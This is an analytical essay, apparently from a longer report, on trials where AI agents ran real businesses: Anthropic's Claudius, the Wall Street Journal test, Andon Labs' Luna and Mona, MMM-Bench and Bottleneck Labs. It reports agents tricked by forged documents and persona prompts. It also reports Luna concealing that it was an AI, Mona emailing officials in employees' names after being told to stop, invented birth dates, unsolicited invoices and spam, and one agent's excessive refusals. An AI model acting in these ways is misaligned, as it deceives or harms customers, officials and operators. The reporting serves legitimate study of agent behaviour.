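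Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) covers the months that followed. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, without training either to run a shop. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always displayed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

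A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Many of these products made a decent profit, and the most popular was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's profits had to pay for the laser.

*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) described seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run with six different models. Together they had taken in just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each, and none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. By December, Anthropic was reporting that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared from its own shops.

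The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls the business profitable, which is fair if profit means the margin on goods. The net profit or loss after staff time and computing costs is unknown. Anthropic joked that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

The improvement is real, but it is hard to say what caused it. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

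### A CEO made from the same model

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. In an interview summarized in The Indie Feed's *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said the reason was that Claudius, like a helpful assistant, agreed when people asked it for free goods.

After Seymour Cash arrived as CEO, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. The CEO refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO.

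Some of those 800 may have been reasonable, such as a refund for an order that never came. Having to ask may also have kept Claudius from proposing the worst deals, which would help explain the fall in discounts. Still, the supervisor was a weak filter, since it approved eight out of nine requests.

Anthropic attributes much more of the improvement to a mundane change, which required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Its prices went up and its promised waits got longer, but both became realistic.

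A required check of this kind adds information that the customer did not supply. If a customer says that $45 is a fair price for a cube and the supplier charges $60, Claudius will see the supplier's price before making an offer. Seymour Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model. Suppose that 30 out of 100 unreasonable requests persuade the shopkeeper. A supervisor that is just as gullible, but makes unrelated mistakes, would approve about 9 of those 30. A copy of the shopkeeper is likely to find the same arguments convincing and might approve nearly all 30. Backlund found that the two agents often made similar decisions.

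In months of operation, Andon Labs never saw an agent working under a CEO try to overrule or bypass it. The problem was the CEO's judgment, and sometimes its arithmetic. In one message to Claudius, the CEO listed the quarter's revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

The two agents also made each other worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In another case, customers were waiting for refunds that only people could issue, and Andon Labs was slow to respond. The CEO agent filled its notes with all-caps text about a "nuclear" payment crisis. Anthropic eventually reduced the late-night rambling with firmer instructions. It considers Clothius more successful than the CEO agent, partly because Clothius had a separate job and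 left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

### Who placed the orders

In the second phase, Claudius still could not pay for anything. Anthropic did not give the agent a payment interface, so that it would always have to check with a human before a purchase. When buying stock, Claudius could only propose payments for someone else to make. This is the lowest level of spending authority, and the same level GPT-4 had in Fall's project two years earlier.

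Claudius had far more freedom in selling. It could set prices, issue discount codes and promise credit without a person's approval, and any of these could lose the shop money. In one of Andon Labs' examples, an agent at one of the seven machines announced a happy hour at which $1 bought $50 of store credit. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When a customer questioned the finances, the agent estimated that the happy hour would cost $493,345 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance, then canceled the orders.

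The human check on purchases stopped at least one fraud. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and used it to persuade an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order.

People did a great deal of other work at Anthropic's shops and the other machines:

- Staff received deliveries, stocked the shelves and processed refunds by hand.
- Andon Labs reviewed outgoing emails. It blocked one to MIT, in which an agent offered to license algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have $1 million.
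- Andon Labs read almost every customer conversation, with other AI models searching the rest of the agents' output for misbehavior. It also reminded agents of their profit goal when customers had led them astray.
- Anthropic's employees stepped in when a deal was illegal. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until someone told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.
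- Anthropic took back control when a vote on the CEO's name went wrong and Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

None of this was secret, but coverage left it out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input", but six months after the start Claudius still needed a person to buy its crisps. In the same article, Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, says that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring.

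### The newsroom test

By autumn, Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company offered a machine to The Wall Street Journal. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the Journal columnist Joanna Stern, describes three weeks with it. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors. Stern stocked it and recorded what was inside, and customers paid on the honor system. Claudius started with $1,000.

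| | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supervisor | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | Stern approved each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| How the goods became free | Long persuasion, then a fake company rule | Forged company documents |

The first version was strict when it had only a handful of customers, and said it would never order a PlayStation 5. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. A colleague, Rob Barry, then accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. It also ordered a PlayStation,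 a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. The headline says "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

A person had to approve purchases in this setup, so Stern presumably approved the PlayStation and the fish. Human approval protects a budget only if the approver wants to protect it, and a columnist writing about an agent's mistakes has little reason to do so.

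After a week the newsroom moved to the second version, which ended the free promotion and at first rejected requests for lower prices. Long then brought a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, and minutes of a board meeting suspending the CEO's powers. Claudius correctly told Seymour Cash that this looked like fraud. Seymour Cash demanded that a board member confirm the meeting, but after more discussion with Claudius it accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

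The second version was better at noticing the trick, and Long had to prepare more to beat it. The test can't measure how much better it was, because the reporters had a week of practice by the time it arrived and Stern doesn't give a separate loss for each version. The test does show that the supervisor became a new weakness, since Claudius's first judgment was right and Long won by getting the CEO to overrule it.

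### Is helpfulness to blame?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful. Companies train chatbots to satisfy the person they are talking to, and a shopkeeper who does that will give away too much. This explains the discounts well, especially why Claudius resumed them a few days after agreeing to stop. Andon Labs found the same eagerness to please in all its agents, including some that ran on OpenAI's models, so it isn't peculiar to Claude. Reminding an agent of its profit goal counteracted this eagerness, which suggests that the agents could run a shop more strictly but didn't by default.

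Eagerness to please does not explain other failures. A shopkeeper eager to please would have sold the Irn-Bru to the customer offering $100, and the invented Venmo account and the blue blazer pleased nobody. Some of the underpricing may have occurred because the agent didn't know what items had cost, since it became less common once the inventory system displayed those costs.

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Stern another explanation for the newsroom collapse. The conversation filled the context window, which may have caused the model to lose track of its goals and rules. The two explanations could both be true, because a model that loses track of its instructions may revert to behavior it learned in training. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that this version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the public one.

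Helpfulness training also doesn't make a model lenient in every setting. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that newer models coordinated their prices when competing in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. But they were dealing with rival sellers, not with a customer asking for a favor.

For now, helpfulness explains the giveaways well but the invented facts and missed sales poorly. Testing this explanation properly would require running the same shop with two versions of one model, one of them trained further on business decisions. Anthropic suggested such training in its first report but had not tried it by the second.

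### Friendly, mischievous customers

Petersson told PYMNTS in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that human customers were the main reason the real shop did worse than the simulation. These customers were unusual because many worked for the company that had built the agent, and tricking it was both a game and a useful test. Willison suggested in *Project Vend* that anyone would be tempted to get a free tungsten cube out of a vending machine, but few people would send an ordinary shop 140 messages to get a free snack.

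The shop's losses therefore don't reliably predict what an agent would lose to ordinary customers, but they are good evidence that particular tricks work, since a forged document needs to succeed only once to reveal a weakness. Criminals would be more patient than the journalists and wouldn't publish their methods. Andon Labs accepts that it gives up some realism to get several attempted tricks a day at each machine.

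The customers also made the job easier by suggesting products and warning Claudius about illegal deals, and they were coworkers whom the staff could identify. Some of the demand probably came from the fun of buying from an AI, as with the craze for metal cubes. A shop on a street would have to find customers without that help.

Andon Labs also looked for signs that its agents were seeking power as an end in itself. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as expected from their instructions to make a profit. None refused to be shut down or tried to collect sensitive information. This is mildly reassuring, though the agents had little opportunity because people were reading their messages and making their purchases.

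In a later test, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for a conference in June 2026. According to Lichtenberg, it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, the kind of trick that had worked at the Journal. It also refused when one of the journalists asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. An agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be useless to its operator. Vendo's bookkeeping was worse. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

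## Field experiments open to the public: an AI-run shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, opened two businesses to the public, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. An AI agent called Luna manages the shop, and one called Mona manages the café. Both could order and pay for stock themselves, which Claudius could not do at Anthropic's office. Neither business had made a profit by the autumn. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, but the company's own account shows that people started and carried out the process.

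### Luna's shop

Andon Labs' founders, Petersson and Backlund, signed a three-year lease on the shop that became Andon Market, in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), they gave Luna, an AI agent, $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours and hired a muralist. NBC News reported that it also signed up for trash collection and a security system. The card put Luna at the third level of spending authority, where an agent pays within a limit that others can revoke.

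Luna stocked board games, candles, books and art prints to create a low-tech atmosphere. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes a random-looking selection with no price tags and far too many candles. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. To paint the storefront, it chose a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it got stuck near the top of an alphabetical menu of locations.

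Luna hired staff through the job site Indeed, with phone interviews of 5 to 15 minutes, and offered some applicants work after a single call. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is more worrying than the candles because Luna left the fact out for a reason that served its goal. The reason may also have been wrong, since Mona's job advertisement in Stockholm said in its first line that an AI was hiring, and about 30 people applied, some of them with PhDs.

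The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in.

Buying something is harder than in an ordinary shop because customers have to pick up a telephone and order from Luna. When two doctors from Beth Israel Deaconess hospital tried this in June, Luna was offline and the clerk had no authority to take any payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, during which payment links failed and Luna sometimes didn't reply. The mugs they ordered arrived broken.

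### What the shop has lost

In April the shop was about $13,000 in the red, according to a Bloomberg story republished as Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September a reporter from the local news site SFGate visited and saw that Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter's article at length, including its remark that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

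The $60,000 balance probably overstates how well the shop did. Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month in rent, or $37,500 for the first five months. If the rent had come out of Luna's money, only $2,500 of the $40,000 would have been left for wages, stock, the mural and the computing. Sales could not have covered the rest, since they didn't even cover the computing. So the balance seems to leave out the rent, the wages or both. If it leaves out only the rent, the shop had spent about $77,500 more than it took in by September, some of it on stock that was still on the shelves.

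A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on December 2, 2026, shows $26,247.21 on the shop's iPad. The figure has no label, so it could be the remaining balance, total sales, or something else. By that date, Luna ran on Claude Fable 5.2.

### Who fired the employee

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The accounts of the dismissal fit together as follows:

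1. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a handbook. According to TechFeed, it called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and for dismissal if the lateness continued.
2. Luna then lost track of the handbook. It recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. For months it gave the employee informal warnings and arranged extra training.
3. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
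4. Luna first suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that the news should come in a conversation, which Pirate Wires (2026) takes to mean from a human.

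Luna proposed the dismissal, and people prompted, approved and executed it. Without the third step, the employee would probably have kept the job much longer. The question about fit may also have steered Luna towards its answer, since Andon Labs' earlier agents readily agreed with whoever was talking to them. One way to check would be to ask Luna the same question, word for word, about a punctual employee.

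Luna had grounds besides lateness for firing the employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes a trip to buy snacks with the company card, which Luna had approved and then forbidden. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store when nobody else was minding the shop, and Luna replied "STOP". But Luna chose a replacement hastily, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview.

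Andon Labs posted that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. Most of the details that undercut this claim also came from Andon Labs, which wrote that Luna had "needed a nudge from us". The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that the AI fired someone but leaves out the part people played.

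Petersson told one interviewer that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and told another that he worried about models becoming "more ruthless". In this case Luna was too lenient. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model responsible, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8.

### Mona's café

Andon Labs rented the café's premises and handed them over to Mona, an AI agent, according to lukaspetersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at first. It woke about every 30 minutes to read email and make decisions, according to Business Today (2026), so it was usually inactive when a customer walked in. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

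The setup went fairly well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured a permit for outdoor seating. But some of its dealings with officials were dishonest. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did the same in another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

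The Associated Press reported in May, in a story carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), that sales had totaled more than $5,700 since the opening in mid-April and that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. After two months, Andon Labs' figures showed about $15,000 paid to suppliers and $9,000 in sales, or $1.67 to suppliers for every dollar from customers, before rent and wages.

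In June a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of 300,000, or about $1,700 of $28,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). That starting sum is higher than the one in the Associated Press story, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money or the screen counted from March 15, a month before the opening. The café lost another 715 kronor on the morning of the reporter's visit. At that rate the money would have run out in 26 days, but the café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has presumably added more.

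#### Eggs without a stove

Mona's orders included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the model's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of that window, she said, Mona "completely forgets" having made it. This would explain a third and fourth first-aid kit, but not the 120 eggs described in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), which quotes the company's report. The café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also deliberately ordered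 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes were spoiling. An inventory system like the one that helped Claudius would prevent forgotten orders, but it wouldn't help an agent choose suitable ingredients.

Mona also accepted offers from unsolicited emails, according to Andon Labs. Strangers can get such an agent to spend money even when the business doesn't need anything.

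#### A new model

By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista Mona had hired, told Nextgov/FCW that the earlier version had been flexible and slow to push. He said the new one checked the stock down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell cinnamon buns to a table. On the day of the visit, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was also unavailable.

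GPT-5.5 may have bought less than Gemini partly because the account was nearly empty by June. Any manager with $1,700 left would be careful about buying stock. Trials such as MMM-Bench, which give several models equal sums, are a better way to compare them.

Some of the old problems remained. Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver couldn't get in. Nextgov/FCW doesn't say which model made these mistakes.

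### What stayed with people

| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The founders signed it | Andon Labs signed it |
| Employment contracts | Andon Labs is the employer | Andon Labs is the employer |
| Permits | Andon Labs obtained them | Mona secured at least the one for outdoor seating |
| Rescue | Luna reports broken tools to "the Board", apparently people at Andon Labs | An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby handles the register and technical problems |
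| Physical work | Clerks | Baristas |

The lease alone commits Andon Labs to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times what it gave Luna. If Luna ran out of money, Andon Labs would still owe the rent. Fortune reports that the shop's employees also have guaranteed pay and full legal protection through Andon Labs, and the company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

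Andon Labs owns the shop and the founders signed its lease, but some of the publicity gives Luna a larger role. The shop's website, Andon Market, lists Luna as "Owner" and describes the business as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique". The page for a podcast episode, *World's first AI store manager*, states that Luna used the $100,000 to sign a lease.

### Luna's account of its own autonomy

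Thirteen days after the shop opened, people on the forum Hacker News were calling it a stunt, and one of them asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. Andon Market's reply, *On Running a Real Business*, appeared under Luna's name. It stated that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or the strategy was unclear. Its examples were that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, which no human had approved beforehand.

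The reply is Luna's own account and included no logs. Luna later lost track of a handbook it had written, so its memory of who decided what is weak evidence. Instead of addressing how autonomous it was, Luna answered a different question, "does Luna own the outcomes?", and said yes, but Andon Labs owns them both legally and financially.

When asked whether it could fire people, Luna had answered "technically yes", but said it would try working with them first. The months of warnings and training showed that it did try. Its claim that it could fire people remains untested, because people carried out the only dismissal.

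SFGate's reporter, by contrast, wrote that Luna needs people to "rubber stamp" any decision. This seems too strong for purchases, because a person who checked every order carefully would probably not have let through 1,000 toilet covers. But that order doesn't prove the claim wrong, since an approver who wants to see what happens may let mistakes pass, as Stern presumably did with the PlayStation at The Wall Street Journal. The logs could settle the matter if they showed who first suggested each order and whether anyone at Andon Labs saw it before payment.

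The clerks' descriptions suggest that Luna does less managing than its title implies. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in a passage Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to pick it up. He nevertheless called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had.

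### Customers who come to see the AI

Some sales come from curiosity about the AI manager and are weak evidence of its ability. The café's figures give a rough idea of how many. It took in about $5,700 in its first two weeks or so, or $400 a day. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, or about $6 each. If Andon Labs' $9,000 sales figure covers the first two months after the opening, the café took in only $3,300 over the next six weeks or so, less than $80 a day.

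By November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Nine purchases at $6 each come to $54. On many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

If demand in November was ordinary, at least four fifths of the early customers came for the novelty. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the menu was missing by then, which would drive away regulars under any manager. Business Today had found the café hard to locate even in April.

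The experiment also hinders sales at the shop. Customers have to order by telephone from an AI, which in September misheard the soda brand Olipop as "lollipop". Some visitors come only to look. During the first hour of the shift that IEEE Spectrum described, two people came in, bought nothing and left with free pins and stickers. An attendant told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

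Luna acknowledged in its reply that some customers came out of curiosity and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. Mona has treated novelty more as part of the product. It told Nextgov/FCW, through Grzelczak, that it wanted a warm neighborhood café where people come because an AI largely runs it. The plan is reasonable, and Fall's $100 project in 2023 also depended on its audience. But other owners could not copy it for long, because AI-run cafés would get less press coverage as they became common.

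### Publicity or research

Barmann describes the shop as having "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admits that reporting on it serves the company's interests. This criticism has some merit. The shop's website advertises its appearance on the front page of The New York Times. Andon Labs earns its money by testing AI models on real-world tasks, and in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets people hand a business over to AI agents. Five months of news stories about Luna probably helped publicize the company.

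Andon Labs defends the experiments by saying that AI agents will soon be doing such jobs anyway, so someone should find out how they behave. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Backlund said the aim was to understand models in situations "that we think will happen a lot in the future". He told Moneywise that the public should see that an AI can hire and manage people, and decide whether it wants that future. Andon Labs also says the café is not a commercial venture, which makes its losses less embarrassing but also makes profit an odd standard to judge it by.

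These purposes are compatible, and a publicity stunt can still reveal real problems. Luna's silence about being an AI and Mona's emails in other people's names occurred in dealings with real applicants and officials, so they would matter just as much even if the shops existed only for marketing. The two doctors' failed purchase is especially good evidence because they had no stake in the company. However, the publicity makes the sales record unreliable, so the experiment shows little about whether an agent can run a shop at a profit.

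SFGate's reporter objected that the experiment wasn't set up to yield proper results. That is a fair objection to conclusions about profit, since there is no similar shop nearby with a human manager and the same $100,000 to compare it with. The objection is less fair if the aim is to find failures, because a single case is enough to show that something can go wrong.

A harder problem for Andon Labs is that its handling of the dismissal conflicts with its stated purpose. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on its investor's website, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and promises organizations that run without them. The company rightly involved humans when a person's job was at stake, but the dismissal therefore tested only how Luna behaves when people prompt it and check its work, not what it would have done alone.

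## Comparative trials: several models given equal sums of real money

In July 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a successor to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) describes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. People could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign contracts, but the AI would do the rest, including designing products, dealing with manufacturers and running the marketing. Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away, and that developers should probably pause before putting such a system into use.

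Those two years ended in July 2025. Since then, several groups have run smaller trials in which multiple models start with the same amount of real money under the same rules. This design makes luck easier to spot than in Suleyman's test, which an AI could pass through a single lucky break. Truth Terminal's wallet, for instance, exceeded $1 million on paper because strangers sent it tokens. Suleyman's retail condition rules out gifts, but an agent might still happen to sell one product that becomes a fad.

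### MMM-Bench: 15 businesses in 77 hours

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published the results of its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and had to come up with the ideas themselves. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received a US bank account, a debit card, card processing through Stripe, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. Like Luna with its company card, the agents could spend within a limit.

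The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Each business also had to offer something customers could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Loss of each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 |
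| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 |

Fable earned most of its revenue from two specialized businesses. Rescheck Desk sold four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, for $316 in total. Same Day Funeral Programs took two orders worth $338 in total, but still lost more money than any other business in the trial. Fable's remaining five sales, four of them at a business called Santa Picked Up, brought in $44.

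MMM-Bench ranks models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that the company thought Astra had concluded this more from pessimism than from data.

The pessimism was correct, at least for these 77 hours, since a business that spent nothing would have finished at $0, ahead of all 15. But a real founder pays for a website and advertising in the first week hoping to earn the money back over months, and the results of a contest that ends on the fourth day include the expense but not most of the return. Fable would have come first by a wide margin if the ranking had been by revenue. Astra's result also doesn't show that the model is bad at business in general, since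 an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a year-long simulation, with an average final balance of about $15,500.

Some of Astra's caution was excessive. According to Faisal, it took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, which makes it hard to open online accounts.

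### False birth dates and requests for help

Sign-up forms often ask for a date of birth, which an AI agent doesn't have. Neon twice made one up. Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra filed 21 requests for human help during the trial.

Faisal says the trial allowed no human help, but also calls Neon the most independent of the three because it completed tasks that the others sent to a human, so a person was apparently available for some things. Neon was independent partly because it was willing to lie on a form, and scoring agents by how seldom they ask for help would have raised its score for that. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have. Mona, which wrote to officials in its colleagues' names, also ran on a Gemini model at first. Two cases are too few to blame the model family, but a trial that gives all models the same forms is a good way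 to check.

### How close Fable came to breaking even

Fable's five businesses lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they spent about $1,711. All of the sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks. Each click brought in about $1.08 and cost up to $2.64, depending on how much of the spending went on advertising.

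Faisal puts the usual rate for a business run by people at about 4%. At that rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, for a loss of only about $70, assuming the 15 extra orders cost nothing to fulfill. If each had cost $10 for printing or postage, the loss would have been about $220.

The estimate also assumes that the extra customers would have spent $63 each, the average for Fable's 11 sales. Two funeral orders made up nearly half of the revenue, so one more or one fewer order of that size would have changed the average a lot. The shortfall from 4% is less likely to be due to chance, since 11 sales from 650 clicks are consistent with a true rate of about 0.9% to 3%. Still, 4% may be too high a standard for a new shop with no reviews. A person starting from nothing that week might not have reached it either, and MMM-Bench had no human contestants for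 comparison.

None of these figures include the cost of running the models. As a rough guide, seven agents in an earlier trial by the start-up Bottleneck Labs used about $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, or $400 each. If the MMM-Bench agents cost the same, the bill for 15 businesses would be $6,000, more than twice their combined losses, and Fable would be a long way from breaking even.

### What five businesses per model can show

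Unlike the two models that ran the Stockholm café in turn, the agents in MMM-Bench all had the same budget, opened on the same day and sold into the same Christmas season. Differences in budget or timing therefore can't explain why Fable made 11 sales and Astra made none. Each model ran five businesses, so the trial also shows how much one model's results vary. Fable's losses ranged from $95 to $503, and its funeral business alone would have made it look much worse than it was.

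The ten losses from Fable and Neon can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and in 60% of these the group averages differ by at least as much as the two models' averages did. The order of second and third place therefore means very little. The same test gives 25% for Astra and Fable, which is also weak evidence of a difference. For Astra and Neon it gives 1.6%, so that difference is probably real, though it may only show that Astra spent less.

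If the true gap between Fable and Neon is the $54 seen here, Andon Labs would need about 95 businesses per model to detect it reliably. Even then, the result would apply only to businesses that run for three days in early December. A shop selling Santa-themed goods might do much worse in January, and one selling permit reports might do better once builders had heard of it.

### Seven models and no rule against spam

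Bottleneck Labs started with a single model. In the trial described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the company gave one agent an existing iPhone app to promote for 24 hours. The agent lied, sent spam and made no new revenue, and the company put the loss at $447. Having tested only one model, it could not tell whether this behavior was specific to GPT 5.6 Sol or common to most models.

It then gave seven models $300 each, along with a computer, a checking account and the instruction to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes large differences among them:

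- Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid audits of public software projects. After email services blocked its messages, it discovered that Stripe emails customers directly when a business sends them an invoice. It sent strangers 50 invoices for a total of $12,350, describing this in its reasoning as "a legitimate sales action".
- Grok 4.5 started a résumé service and collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from Hacker News. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Grok also sent $81 in unsolicited invoices.
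- GPT 5.6 Sol offered to fix web pages, and sent 20 sales messages that nobody answered.
- Meta's Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. Most of the others also slept for the majority of their time.

When Bottleneck Labs noticed the invoices, it stopped Qwen and Grok and voided every invoice. The seven agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, and their only revenue was $5 that Grok paid itself. The company published complete logs of the agents' messages and actions, so outsiders can check its account. Andon Labs has not published logs this complete for the shop.

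The comparison shows that the worst behavior was not universal and that much depends on the rules. MMM-Bench banned unsolicited messages, and its agents bought advertisements and made 12 sales. The agents at Bottleneck Labs had no such ban, sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. The newer models in MMM-Bench may account for some of the difference. Still, it seems unwise to tell any agent with an email account to make as much money as possible without saying how.

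### Alpha Arena: six models trading crypto

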